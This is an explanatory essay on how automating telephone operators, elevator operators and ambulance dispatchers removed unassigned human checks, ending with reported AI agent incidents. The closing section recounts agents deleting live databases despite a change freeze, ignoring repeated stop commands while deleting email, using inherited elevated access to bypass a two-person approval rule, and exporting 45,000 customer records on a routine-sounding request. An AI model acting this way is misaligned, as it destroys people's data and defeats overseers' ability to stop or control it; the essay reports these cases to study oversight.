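# What Happens to Oversight When the People Inside a System Are Automated Away

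## How telephone exchanges and elevators came to run without operators

Telephone operators connected calls by hand, and elevator operators drove the cars in tall buildings. Both were ordinary city jobs in the first half of the twentieth century, and machines took over nearly all of the work before the century ended. The change took decades. The Bell System, the group of American telephone companies under AT&T, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Elevators that passengers could run themselves reached private houses in the 1890s but large office buildings only around 1950.

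Telephone and elevator operators did more than their employers paid them for. They could notice a mistake, send for help, discourage a thief, or refuse to go along with something. They could also listen in on calls, misroute them on purpose, or leave people waiting. The engineers who designed the replacements determined what happened to these abilities, sometimes without realizing they had a choice. Companies are in a similar position now that AI systems are taking over office work that people used to pass to one another.

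An *intermediary* is a person who handles each case, call or passenger on the way to its outcome or destination. Telephone and elevator operators are good examples because the record of their removal is long and detailed, down to the number of calls an operator could answer in an hour.

### One call through a manual exchange

In a *manual exchange*, operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. When a caller lifted the receiver, a lamp lit near the socket, or jack, for that caller's line. The "A" operator sitting there, usually a young woman, plugged in a cord, which put out the lamp, and asked for the number. According to Telephone Tribute's *Survey of Telephone Switching*, each line also had a second lamp and jack seven panels further along the board, so a colleague could answer if the nearest operator was busy.

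The operator's next step depended on the size of the place. In a small office every line ended within her reach, so she plugged in the other end of the cord and rang the bell herself. In a city she was the "A" operator, and she passed the number to a "B" operator, whose board carried the called exchange's lines, up to about 10,500. On older boards the A operator pressed a key to speak into the B operator's headset, gave the number, and was told which trunk (a line between the two boards) to use. On newer boards she picked a free trunk herself, and plugging into it connected her to the B operator's headset. The B operator checked that the called line was free, plugged the trunk into its jack and rang. The A operator kept control of the call. She watched for the lamps that showed the parties had hung up, pulled the cords, and wrote a billing ticket if the call needed one.

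*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a study of AT&T by two economists, describes the other operators who helped when a call could not be completed this way. Tandem operators linked an A operator to exchanges she could not reach directly. Long-distance operators connected calls between towns. Information operators looked up numbers by name or address, and intercept operators helped callers who had a bad number, a lost connection or trouble on the line.

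At peak times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. *Telephone Service* (1921), a US Bureau of Standards handbook on manual and automatic systems, gives a planning figure of 230 standard calls an hour for an A operator, or one every sixteen seconds. A B operator at full load had about four seconds per call. She also had no key for listening on her trunks, because she took her orders from A operators and had no need to talk to callers. So on a local call, only the A operator could notice anything in a caller's voice, and she had about sixteen seconds to do it while other lamps were lighting.

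An operator did not necessarily know the people she served. Feigenbaum and Gross write that operators built relationships with customers, but the Bureau of Standards reported that in large cities the average operator might stay as little as a year after about three weeks of training. Operators who recognised their subscribers by voice were probably more common in small exchanges than in large ones.

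### The same call through Strowger's switch

A *dial exchange* is a telephone office where the caller's dialling sets the switches, without an operator. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker whose local operator was allegedly redirecting his calls, invented the first automatic switch in 1889. The developed system handled a call to 4388, the example number in British Telephones' *Strowger or Step by Step Exchanges*, as follows.

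1. The caller lifts the handset, which closes a circuit. A small switch on the caller's line sweeps across a row of contacts, passes the busy ones and stops at a free "first selector". The caller hears dial tone.
2. The caller dials 4. As the dial spins back it breaks the current four times, and each break lifts the selector's arm by one level. At the fourth level the arm turns on its own until it finds a free trunk to a second selector, which serves the thousand lines whose numbers begin with 4.
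3. The caller dials 3. The second selector rises three levels and finds a free "connector" for the hundred lines that begin with 43.
4. The caller dials 8 and then 8 again. The connector rises eight levels, turns eight steps, and comes to rest on line 4388.
5. The connector tests the line. If the line is busy, the caller hears a buzzing tone. If it is free, the connector rings the bell, lets the caller hear the ringing, and joins the two lines when someone answers. After both parties hang up, all the switches drop back.

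An office with 10,000 lines needed a thousand each of first selectors, second selectors and connectors to handle ten simultaneous calls per hundred lines.

This sequence reproduces each routine act of the operators but not their judgement, so engineers had to plan around its absence. For instance, a caller who jiggled the hook before dialling could send the same pulse as one who dialled 1. An operator would have asked again, but the equipment could not, so telephone companies avoided starting subscribers' numbers with 1. According to the Bureau of Standards, delay could now come only from too little equipment, faulty equipment, or a caller who misused the dial. The last cause was new, because callers now did part of the operator's job.

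After conversion to dial, callers could still reach a person, usually a long-distance or assistance operator, by dialling 0. This is an early case of *escalation*, passing a case the system cannot handle to a person who can. Operators were also needed to time long-distance calls, and in the few places where companies charged for each local call, callers on shared lines still went through a manual board. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that conversion cut the number of operators in a city by nearly half. In 1917, AT&T's engineers had predicted a cut of 70 to 80 per cent, but they had large multi-exchange cities in mind, while the later estimate covers cities of up to 100,000 people. The operators who stayed were older on average, which the economists take as a sign that the remaining calls were the harder ones.

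### Sixty years of conversion

Independent companies bought Strowger's equipment first, mainly for small rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T ran trials in the early 1900s and concluded that automatic equipment neither saved much money nor gave better service than its operators. By 1917 automatic switching could match the operators for speed and accuracy, and the company began to recommend it for cities with several exchanges. Norfolk, Virginia, received the first Bell dial telephones in November 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of the Bell System by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last manual exchange, which was on Santa Catalina Island off California, an island of about 2,000 people, switched over on 4 June 1978.

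The total number of operators rose in the early years of dial because the telephone network was growing faster than machines could displace them. Feigenbaum and Gross report census figures of about 140,000 operators in the American telephone industry in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930.

Large cities converted first because they had the most to save. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion. Each new subscriber also made it harder for operators to handle everyone else's calls, because there were more exchange names to learn and more trunks to find. The cost of manual service therefore rose roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and the savings from automatic switching rose with it. By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in the two economists' sample had at least some dial service, compared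 with 79 per cent of the next fifty, 31 per cent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest. AT&T also complained of rising wages and a shortage of suitable young women, but cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert any sooner.

Other countries were about as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so it is hard to blame the American delay on AT&T's position as a regulated private monopoly.

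The change was more sudden for the operators, since most small cities converted in one night. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced women through the census. Those who were operators when their city converted were more likely to be in lower-paid work or have no job ten years later. Women who came of age after the conversion found work at the same rate as before, much of it in offices and services.

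### Why replacing one task meant redesigning many

City size explains the order in which places converted, but not why AT&T took thirty years to begin, even though it had capital, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switching closely. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the obstacle was that call switching was an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with nearly all of the firm's other tasks.

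City callers used to ask an operator for an exchange by name and then give four digits. A dial can send only digits, so AT&T put letters beside them to let callers dial the first part of the exchange's name. Subscribers then needed new telephones, new numbers, new directories and lessons in dialling, which the companies gave through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations. Some exchanges needed new buildings. Exchange managers had to find other ways of providing information, handling emergency calls, monitoring calls and helping callers in difficulty, all of which had gone through the A operator. They also had to hire temporary operators for the months before the changeover. Accountants had to move costs from wages to capital, and regulators had to approve any change in rates.

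The two economists put the argument into a small model. A firm carries out *n* activities, and each activity combines a task of its own with one task that all of them share, here call switching. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2. If both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic, the cost falls by a further β, because they fit together. Starting from a cost of 1, each activity then costs:

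- 1 − β if both tasks are manual;
- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task;
- 1 − α − β if it automates both.

Automating the switchboard alone makes sense only when α/2 is larger than β, which measures how much the fit between tasks matters. Otherwise, the firm loses by automating one task at a time. It can still gain by automating every task, but it then pays the fixed cost of automation *n* + 1 times instead of once, and the machines must save enough to cover that. The firm therefore waits until the machines are good enough or the market is large enough, then automates many tasks at once.

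The list of changes, drawn from company archives and histories, is persuasive, but the statistical evidence is narrower and cannot show that the need for these changes caused the delay. The statistics compare staffing in cities before and after conversion, using census returns from 1910 to 1940, and show that the mix of jobs changed well beyond the switchboard. After conversion there were more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, fewer electricians, and fewer workers under each manager.

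Feigenbaum and Gross also consider the rival explanation that switching was hard to automate because the operator's job bundled it with other tasks, such as monitoring calls and writing tickets, and AT&T could not easily separate them. They reject this because AT&T did separate them and gave the leftover tasks to other workers. That is a fair answer for tasks the company knew about, but it would not have known to reassign things that operators did without instruction.

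### From the hand rope to the push button

Elevator operators lost their tasks one by one over about sixty years. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces the process through patents. On the hydraulic elevators of the 1880s, the operator pulled a rope that ran over pulleys to a valve. On early electric elevators, he used a switch in the car to control direction, speed and stopping. To stop level with a landing, he had to return the switch to neutral at the right distance from the landing. He also opened and closed the doors, and passengers told him where they wanted to go.

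Inventors began using push buttons in 1886, at first only to replace the rope. The early buttons moved the car only while someone held them down. In an 1891 patent application, Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., gave the car one button for each floor, which a passenger had to press only once. He also put a switch under the car's floor so that a passenger's weight disconnected the landing buttons and nobody outside could call an occupied car away. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, designed his system of 1894 and 1895 specifically for unskilled users in private houses.

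John Ihlder and his colleagues at Otis, the leading elevator company, developed the version that sold, which Otis marketed from 1898. An open door broke the electrical circuit, so the car could not move. A rotating drum, the "floor controller", tracked the car's position, slowed the car and stopped it at the chosen floor. A stop button let passengers change their minds. A committee of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, examined the machine in 1902 and saw why it was hard to do without an operator. With an attendant aboard, the committee wrote, "a great deal can be left to the discretion of the operator". In a private house there would be, as quoted in Elevator World, "no one near at hand to rectify mistakes". The committee tested the car in every combination of events its members could think of, and recommended the inventors for a medal.

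These house elevators were slow and answered one call at a time, which was not enough for busy buildings. In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for patents on several related systems. One kept an operator, another ran without one, and a third, for department stores, stopped at every floor automatically while the operator worked the doors and announced the merchandise.

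| Task | Hand-driven car | House elevator, 1898 | Otis 1925, with operator | Otis 1925, without operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the car | Operator | Passenger's button | Operator's lever | Passenger's button |
| Stopping level with the floor | Operator | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Choosing which calls to answer | Operator | One call at a time | Automatic | Automatic |
| Opening and closing doors | Operator | Passenger | Operator's lever | Mostly the passenger |

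The two general-purpose designs had different control panels. The panel in the car with an operator had a safety switch that cut the power, a switch behind glass that let the car run with its doors open in a fire, a switch for passing floors when the car was full, a half-speed switch, a switch to the motor that levelled the car at landings, for use if the main motor failed, and a wheel for reversing direction. Passengers in the other car had floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch. Elevator World interprets the longer panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings. The panel also shows roughly what Otis thought an operator was for once the car could drive itself.

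Owners of apartment houses cared about cost and reliability. An Otis representative told building managers in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year. Gray also quotes a 1926 trade article that praised the automatic car because, unlike some operators, it "never loafs in the hallways" and does not miss a floor. The people making these points had an interest in selling elevators, but inattentive operators were presumably familiar enough to make the pitch persuasive. Some buildings paid an operator only for the rush hours and ran the car automatically for the rest of the day. Otis advertised the new system in July 1926 as a companion to the dial telephone.

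Tall buildings kept operators in elevators that already stopped by themselves. The Empire State Building opened in 1931 with elevators of this type. Popular Science reported at the time that Otis had first developed their controls for slow apartment-house elevators with no operator. Large buildings also employed a "starter" in the lobby to direct the operators and dispatch the cars. By June 1927, automatic signals had reduced the starter to a figurehead in many buildings and eliminated the job in others, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive.

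The decisive step came in 1950, five years after a strike by New York's elevator operators. Otis' *Our history* describes the eleven-storey Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas as the first with the company's high-speed elevators and no operators. Nichols, in *The Evolution of Elevators*, calls this the first operatorless elevator, but elevators that passengers run themselves with buttons had appeared about half a century earlier.

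Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, considered operatorless cars impractical in busy office buildings. In 1952 he received a patent for the "Telestarter", in which an operator at a lobby console would watch each car by television, ask passengers for their floors through a loudspeaker and press the buttons for them. Charles Lerch, a Chicago elevator engineer, tried instead to replace particular judgements that operators had made. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* recounts that operators used to drive past waiting passengers when the car was full. Lerch thought load-weighing devices were poor at detecting a full car because people differ so much in weight, so he designed a floor of sprung panels that would register how much of it people were standing on.

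The best-known figures for the decline come from Thomas Shortman, a union president, who said New York City had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in late 1963, a fall of about 70 per cent. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) retells the news item of 29 November 1963 that reported them. These are a union leader's round numbers, not a count, so they are a better guide to the scale of the loss than to its exact size. The same item gives firmer figures for the Empire State Building, which had 100 operators for 74 elevators and planned to automate 58 of the cars by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million. Its managers expected to dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years.

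The economist James Bessen examined the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the elevator operator, as Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reported.

### Checks that nobody assigned

*Formal oversight* is checking that an organisation assigns, records, and holds someone answerable for. Manual exchanges had a lot of it. Supervisors watched over small groups of operators, and a chief operator directed the supervisors. Trained observers could also secretly connect to any line and follow a call from beginning to end, timing and recording each step.

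An *informal check* is checking that an intermediary does in passing, which nobody assigned or measured. Suppose an elevator operator sees a small child, riding alone, about to get out at the wrong floor, and holds the door shut. The building's owner did not hire him for that and has no record that he did it. Four conditions pick out such cases:

1. The person saw each case, and not just a sample or the cases that someone chose to send.
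2. The person could perceive that something was wrong.
3. The person could do something about it, such as stopping, asking a question or calling someone.
4. Nobody had assigned the person to do so.

The answers depend more on where a person sat than on the job title. An A operator on a local call met the first three conditions. A B operator handled every call that came to her board and could have pulled any plug, but she heard only a number from a colleague, so she could perceive little apart from a busy line. The fourth condition has to be checked against the employer's documents. AT&T's 1917 list of operators' duties includes "Do trouble work" and giving information to subscribers, so helping a caller with a faulty line was part of the job. It is less clear whether staying on the line with a frightened caller was too, and this may have varied between companies.

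The first three conditions allow harm as much as good. An operator who could hear the caller and control the connection could catch a wrong number, but she could also eavesdrop or send a customer to a rival business.

Several other roles look similar but fail the test. A supervisor is assigned to check and usually looks at only some of the cases. A *human in the loop*, whose approval the system needs before it acts, may see every case, but checking is that person's whole assignment. An employer may also keep someone to do the machine's work when it fails, such as a person who waits in the basement to run an elevator by hand during a breakdown. That person sees nothing until the breakdown.

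A *substitute* is a device, rule, law or new job that takes over a function the removed person performed. Examples include the busy tone, the door contact on Ihlder's elevator, Lerch's sprung floor and the assistance operator reached by dialing 0. Formal oversight can also be a substitute. In the cities that converted to dial, Feigenbaum and Gross found small increases in managers and quality-control staff while the number of operators fell. That would fit a shift from checking in passing to scheduled checks, although census job titles don't show what the new staff looked at.

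The same vocabulary applies to office work. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without instruction at each one. An *AI-mediated workflow* is a chain of work in which AI systems do some or all of the steps between request and result. Feigenbaum and Gross connect their findings to AI using a distinction from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Some AI tools fit into an existing process with little disturbance, as fraud detection does in a payment system. Others are productive only after a firm redesigns the process around them. An agent that takes over a series of hand-offs between people is likely to need such a redesign, much as the dial telephone did.

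When a firm receives a supplier's invoice, one clerk might enter it, another match it to an order, and a manager approve any payment above a certain amount. The manager is a human in the loop. The clerk who does the matching is employed to compare two documents, but she may also know that the supplier moved out of its premises last year, and say so. If the firm gives the matching to an AI agent, its process chart will show the matching done and the manager still in place, but not the loss of the clerk's remark, which was never on the chart.

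## Catching errors before they spread

In any system that handles thousands of cases a day, some cases contain mistakes. To catch a mistake in passing, an intermediary has to notice it during her ordinary work, have time to stop the case before it goes further, and repair the mistake, which often means finding out what somebody intended. Each step can fail on its own. A clerk may spot a wrong address after the van has left, or hold the parcel back in time but have no way of finding the right address.

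### Wrong numbers

A caller at a manual exchange might ask for a number that no longer existed, or remember the exchange but only three of the four digits. The A operator heard the problem before she connected the call, so the mistake had not yet disturbed anyone. She could ask whom the caller wanted. If she couldn't resolve the problem in a few seconds, she could pass the call to the information or intercept operators, who specialised in such cases.

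In *Machine Switching for the Bell System*, AT&T engineers Gherardi and Charlesworth (1920) described the system that would replace telephone operators in large cities. Directories would print the first three letters of each exchange name in capitals, as in PENnsylvania 5280. The caller would wait for a dial tone, then dial the three letters and four figures. A device called a "sender" would store them and use them to control the switches. If the caller dialed too few, the call would not go through, and a maintenance employee would answer it and explain the mistake, unless the caller had already hung up and tried again. If the called line was out of order, the equipment would connect the caller to an operator. Some automatic exchanges also sent calls for discontinued numbers to an information desk.

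People therefore kept much of the repair work, while the equipment took over detection. It could detect only faults its designers had defined beforehand, such as a missing digit or a dead line. If a caller dialled a complete but wrong number for a working line, the equipment connected him, and the first person who could notice the mistake was the stranger who answered. An operator would have missed some of these mistakes too, because she had no reason to doubt a clearly stated number unless the caller also mentioned a name.

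AT&T put much of its effort into preventing callers' mistakes. According to Gherardi and Charlesworth, the company rejected other numbering plans because they would have changed all the existing numbers or used combinations that callers found difficult. The plan it chose kept the familiar exchange names, so one directory entry served both manual and dial telephones. The companies also taught people to dial, though some subscribers resented having to place their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some may have hired secretaries to place and take their calls, which would have brought back an intermediary at the subscriber's expense. By 1960 Bell researchers were testing how push-button design affected callers' speed and accuracy.

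Operators also made mistakes. In a city, the caller spoke the number to an A operator, who often repeated it to a B operator. Either could mishear it, and many errors on manual boards arose between the two. Dialling removed both risks, even when someone with a dial telephone called an exchange that was still manual, because the number then lit up on a panel in front of the B operator. Inexperience made matters worse. AT&T admitted in its annual report for 1919, summarised in the magazine that carried Gherardi and Charlesworth's article, that turnover among operators had at one time reached 80,000 a year and that having so many new recruits had seriously affected the service.

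The same issue has a story that shows operators at their best. A customer in Marquette, Michigan, asked for St. Peter at the Golden Gate, and the operator reached Joseph St. Peter at the Golden Gate Hotel in Munising. The magazine told it as a joke, but according to an economic history from the Richmond Fed, Bell managers believed that operators' flexibility and intelligence allowed a level of service that automatic equipment could not match.

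Feigenbaum and Gross write that AT&T's 1917 recommendation of automatic switching rested on a comparison of speed, accuracy, cost, versatility, customers' opinions and the difficulty of finding operators. The machines had only matched the operators on accuracy. An error rate for connections presumably counts calls that went somewhere other than the number requested, so it would not count the times an operator corrected a number that the caller had wrong.

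AT&T's trial in Newark, New Jersey, had a related limit. At three exchanges, operators listened to callers as before and keyed the numbers into the new machinery. This let the company test the switches, but because callers did not dial, it could not learn how often they would misdial.

### The elevator operator's judgements

A misdialled call usually required only an apology, but an elevator operator's mistake could injure someone, so engineers tried to make such mistakes impossible. Passengers could trip if the operator of a hand-driven car misjudged a stop, until automatic levelling removed the need for that judgement. The operator also had to keep the doors shut while the car moved, a duty that the door contact on the Otis house elevator took over. On later elevators, a sensitive edge or a light beam reopens the doors if someone is in the way, replacing the operator's check before closing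 them.

Charles Lerch, the Chicago engineer who designed the sprung floor, concluded from such devices that automatic elevators were "substantially safer" because doors and levelling no longer depended on "fallible human judgment". He wrote this in a patent application of May 1953, which Elevator World quotes. It is a good argument about any mistake that a device rules out, but Lerch was introducing his own invention, not reporting a count of accidents. Testing his claim would require comparing accidents per journey in similar cars with and without operators, and allowing for any new doors and controls that owners installed when they dismissed the operators.

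Lerch then turned to a problem with operatorless cars. People waiting at a landing often walked into people trying to get out, whereas an operator could tell them to stand back. Lerch proposed a warning light that came on only if the car had stopped because someone inside had pressed the button for that floor, and said a bell or a recorded voice would also work. In 1954, a twelve-storey office building in San Antonio, Texas, installed the light, which flashed "OUT" in blue. The president of the company that owned the building said it would observe the results closely, but Elevator World's historian found no record of the results or of any other installation. The light also had a built-in weakness, because pressing a button didn't prove that a passenger wanted that floor. If someone pressed the wrong one, the people outside would stand back even though nobody was getting out.

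His other 1953 application was for the sprung floor. An operator with a full car could switch off the signal panel and drive past the landings, and only the starter in the lobby could object. Lerch's substitute had a small switch beside each floor panel, and once most of the switches were down, the car stopped answering calls. The device could measure how much of the floor people occupied, but only an operator could ask whether they would squeeze up for one more. Lerch's drawings of the system still show an operator in the car.

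### The London Ambulance Service in October 1992

Elevator engineers replaced these judgements one at a time over several decades, but the London Ambulance Service tried to replace a whole chain of them on a single morning. The official account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written by a three-person team.

Under the old system, a control assistant who took an emergency call wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book, and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague collected the forms from a central point and sorted them among three divisions of the city. Because the calls came together there, this person could see when two forms described the same accident and treat them as one. An allocator for the division then chose an ambulance. The allocator kept forms showing where each vehicle was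 and what its crew was doing, and updated them with information from the radio operator. A despatcher then telephoned the ambulance station, or the radio operator called a crew already on the road. The process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

The inquiry team saw weaknesses in this arrangement. Staff relied on memory and judgement to spot duplicates, which the team called "error prone", and allocators relied partly on intuition to know where vehicles were. When a caller rang back about a late ambulance, an assistant often had to leave the desk to find out. Everyone the team consulted wanted a computer system.

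Managers ordered a system meant to let call-takers handle most cases from start to finish. Tracking equipment reported each vehicle's position, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal. If the software found an ambulance within eleven minutes of the incident, the call-taker could accept the suggestion and send the ambulance. Only the remaining cases needed an allocator's judgement.

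This design depended on almost perfect information. Every signal had to arrive, and crews had to press the right buttons in the right order and take the vehicle the computer had assigned. But the radio had blind spots, and crews sometimes took a different vehicle. A formula error, which the suppliers did not fix until October 1992, also left every fifty-third vehicle in the fleet unidentified.

For most of 1992, the London Ambulance Service used parts of its computer dispatch system alongside paper records and manual checks. Staff took calls on the computer and printed them out, and allocators corrected the vehicle records by hand and overrode the system's bad suggestions. At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, managers withdrew the paper forms. They also rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and began to run London as one area instead of three.

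The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found that the computer system worked the same way that day as it had before. But the people who had been correcting its information could no longer do so easily. The comparison is unusually good evidence of how much their corrections had mattered, although it is not a clean experiment, because managers changed several things at once and there were too few people to answer the telephones.

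The failure built up over the day. Staff could cope while there were few calls. As the number rose, the computer had the wrong position or status for more and more vehicles, so it sent two ambulances to one incident or chose one that was too far away, which left fewer for the next incident. If a crew had not pressed its buttons in the expected order, the software put a call that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list. Irregularities also produced "exception messages" for staff to clear, and uncleared messages produced more messages. The lists slowed the computer and grew until entries scrolled off the top of the screen. At one stage staff cleared the whole queue of exceptions to speed up the system, which probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance.

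Meanwhile, people still waiting rang again. The software did not recognise all the duplicates, so old incidents appeared as new ones, and the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes lost calls, calls that reached an answering machine, and ambulances that took several hours to arrive.

Managers tried to help by telling crews and controllers to keep voice radio to a minimum, to free the channels for data. More of the computer's instructions then reached the ambulances, but the inquiry team concluded that the benefit was lost because staff were not talking to each other and so did not correct wrong or duplicate allocations.

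On 28 October the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry team disagreed. On both days the service carried fewer patients than its daily average for October. The increase in calls came largely from duplicates that the system had missed and from people asking where their ambulance was.

On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to printing out the calls and asking the nearest station which vehicle to send. With extra call-takers, this worked reasonably well until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the computer froze. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory each time the service sent a vehicle, and the memory had run out. The backup computer did not take over because the supplier had set it up only for the paperless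 version of the system. Staff listened to the tapes to make sure they had not lost any calls, then carried on with paper and telephones. The disruption was small because it was a quiet hour.

Whether anyone died because of the October failure is disputed. The press reported 20 possible deaths, and a trade union said that the computer had led directly to patients dying. The inquiry team replied that coroners had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. *Safety failure*, a later account of the collapse, still says about 20 lives were lost, though this is an allegation. Nobody disputes that there were long delays.

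The inquiry team recommended that the service introduce another computer system in stages. People would keep choosing the ambulances, with better information, until the vehicle data was almost completely accurate. The service eventually computerised its dispatch, and by 2017 it was receiving 1.6 million calls a year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes contingency plans that cover IT failures as well as terrorist attacks.

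### Work done by AI agents

Programmers also catch errors in passing. A programmer who writes a function reads it at least once, while writing it, and may notice then that a condition is reversed. In many teams a second programmer reads each change before it goes live, a form of formal oversight called code review. When an AI agent writes the code, no person does the first reading unless somebody decides to, and the review may be the only time a person looks at the code. A firm can assign the review to another AI system, but that system may miss the same errors as the first.

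Incident records show where detection has failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of failure, and an incident can count under more than one. It also separates low-autonomy cases, in which a person is involved in each of the AI system's contributions, from high-autonomy cases, in which the system leads and the person delegates, approves or watches. Four of the twelve kinds concern what happens after something has gone wrong, and they correspond closely to noticing, stopping and repairing.

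| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone can see the failure, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tries to stop the system or take over, and fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

These figures describe what people reported, and Wang and colleagues warn against using them to measure how common each failure is. An error that nobody noticed cannot appear in a database, so the first row contains only errors that were discovered late. The second row is the only one where most incidents involved high autonomy. The researchers draw no conclusion from differences between the counts, but their cases suggest that this one arises because an agent working alone may report back only after it has acted.

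The clearest example of an undetected error in code comes from Lovable, a service that builds applications from requests in ordinary language. Its agent wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. Nothing caught the error before publication, and more than 170 applications went live with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. The code was valid but did the wrong thing. To catch such an error, a reviewer or a test has to check the code against its purpose.

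People can also catch errors late when they are closely involved in the work. The consulting firm Deloitte charged an Australian government department A$440,000 for a report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication.

An error can happen too fast for anyone who notices it to stop it. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS when it deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it. The deletion took about nine seconds, compared with the about sixteen seconds that an A operator at a switchboard had for each call. The agent used an access token that the company had obtained for managing domain names but that also allowed deletion.

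Another case in the same collection is closer to the work of the clerk who matches invoices. An agent that reconciled accounts at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. No one had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had gone. A clerk might have asked why anyone needed so many records, although clerks also fall for such requests.

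Some people noticed an error as it happened but could not stop it before it did damage. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software delete her email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, without effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Shutting it down could not recover the time lost by technicians already on the road.

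Whether an agent's error can be repaired depends on what the action leaves intact. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing stored files for one project, deleted a section of a user's disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and most attempts to recover the data failed. Another agent, while testing what it could do with a booking system, removed a person from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That person had never dealt with the agent and had no way to object.

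Companies can try to prevent such actions with instructions or technical limits. A customer of Replit, which also makes a coding agent, had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his company's live database anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one more request for the agent to weigh. A limit on the agent's permissions works more like the contact on an elevator door, because it blocks the action whatever the agent concludes.

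Amazon had a rule of this stronger kind, which normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. It failed for a different reason. In December 2025 an engineer assigned Amazon's Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. This was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. Such a review gives a person time to stop a change, but only if the approver is alert enough to see what is wrong with it.

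## Emergencies and local knowledge

An emergency call may contain no mistake. A caller whose barn is burning may ask for the right number in the ordinary way. To help, an intermediary has to recognise that the case is not routine and know whom to call. That knowledge often includes facts that no directory lists, such as where the doctor is having dinner.

### Operators who knew the town

Nellie Carpenter ran the exchange at Randalia, Iowa, from 1920 to 1942. The switchboard stood in the house she rented from the telephone company and served 131 subscribers, 101 of them on farms. In *Making the Connection*, her son Vern Carpenter recalled that the office closed at 9.30 p.m. but that the family never left the house empty and answered emergency calls at any hour. When a neighbour's baby was due, they listened for the telephone after bedtime in case someone needed a doctor. If a household in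 town did not answer an urgent call at night, Nellie might send her son to wake them.

She could also speak to everyone at once. She gave a "general ring" of ten to fifteen short rings, which was the signal for subscribers to pick up their receivers, and then announced that a farm was on fire and needed help. She used the same ring to announce strawberries at five cents a quart. In North Dakota, according to the Hazen Star (1987), merchants paid as much as 50 cents for such an announcement. Subscribers therefore couldn't tell from the ring whether the matter was urgent.

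Other operators had similar local knowledge. Kentucky Living's *Before smartphones* recounts that the two doctors in Auburn, Kentucky, told the operator where to reach them when they went out for the evening. She could set off the fire siren from her switchboard, and the volunteer firemen rang her to ask where the fire was. Dennis Hall, who worked switchboards in California in the 1970s, told The Daily Yonder that when a caller reported a house on fire at Lawson's Corner, he knew which fire department was closer.

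An operator could also pass one person's news to others who needed it. On 22 June 1938 a farmer warned the telephone office in Pilot Rock, Oregon, of heavy rain on a creek upstream. Two operators stayed to alert as many residents and ranchers as they could. The flood wrecked most businesses on one side of Main Street but killed nobody, according to *Telephone operators save Pilot Rock residents from flood* (2018). An automatic exchange would have connected the farmer to whatever number he dialled, and the warning would have spread only if whoever answered passed it on.

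Most of these stories were told from memory, decades later, by operators, their children or customers who were fond of them. People whose calls went unanswered had less reason to write down their memories. The telephone companies also stood to gain from such stories. Levine's *‘A kind of human machine’*, a history of Iowa's operators, describes how companies promoted the image of the friendly "hello girl". According to THG, a telephone history group, the Bell System gave hundreds of medals for public service and bravery and hung commemorative plaques in its buildings.

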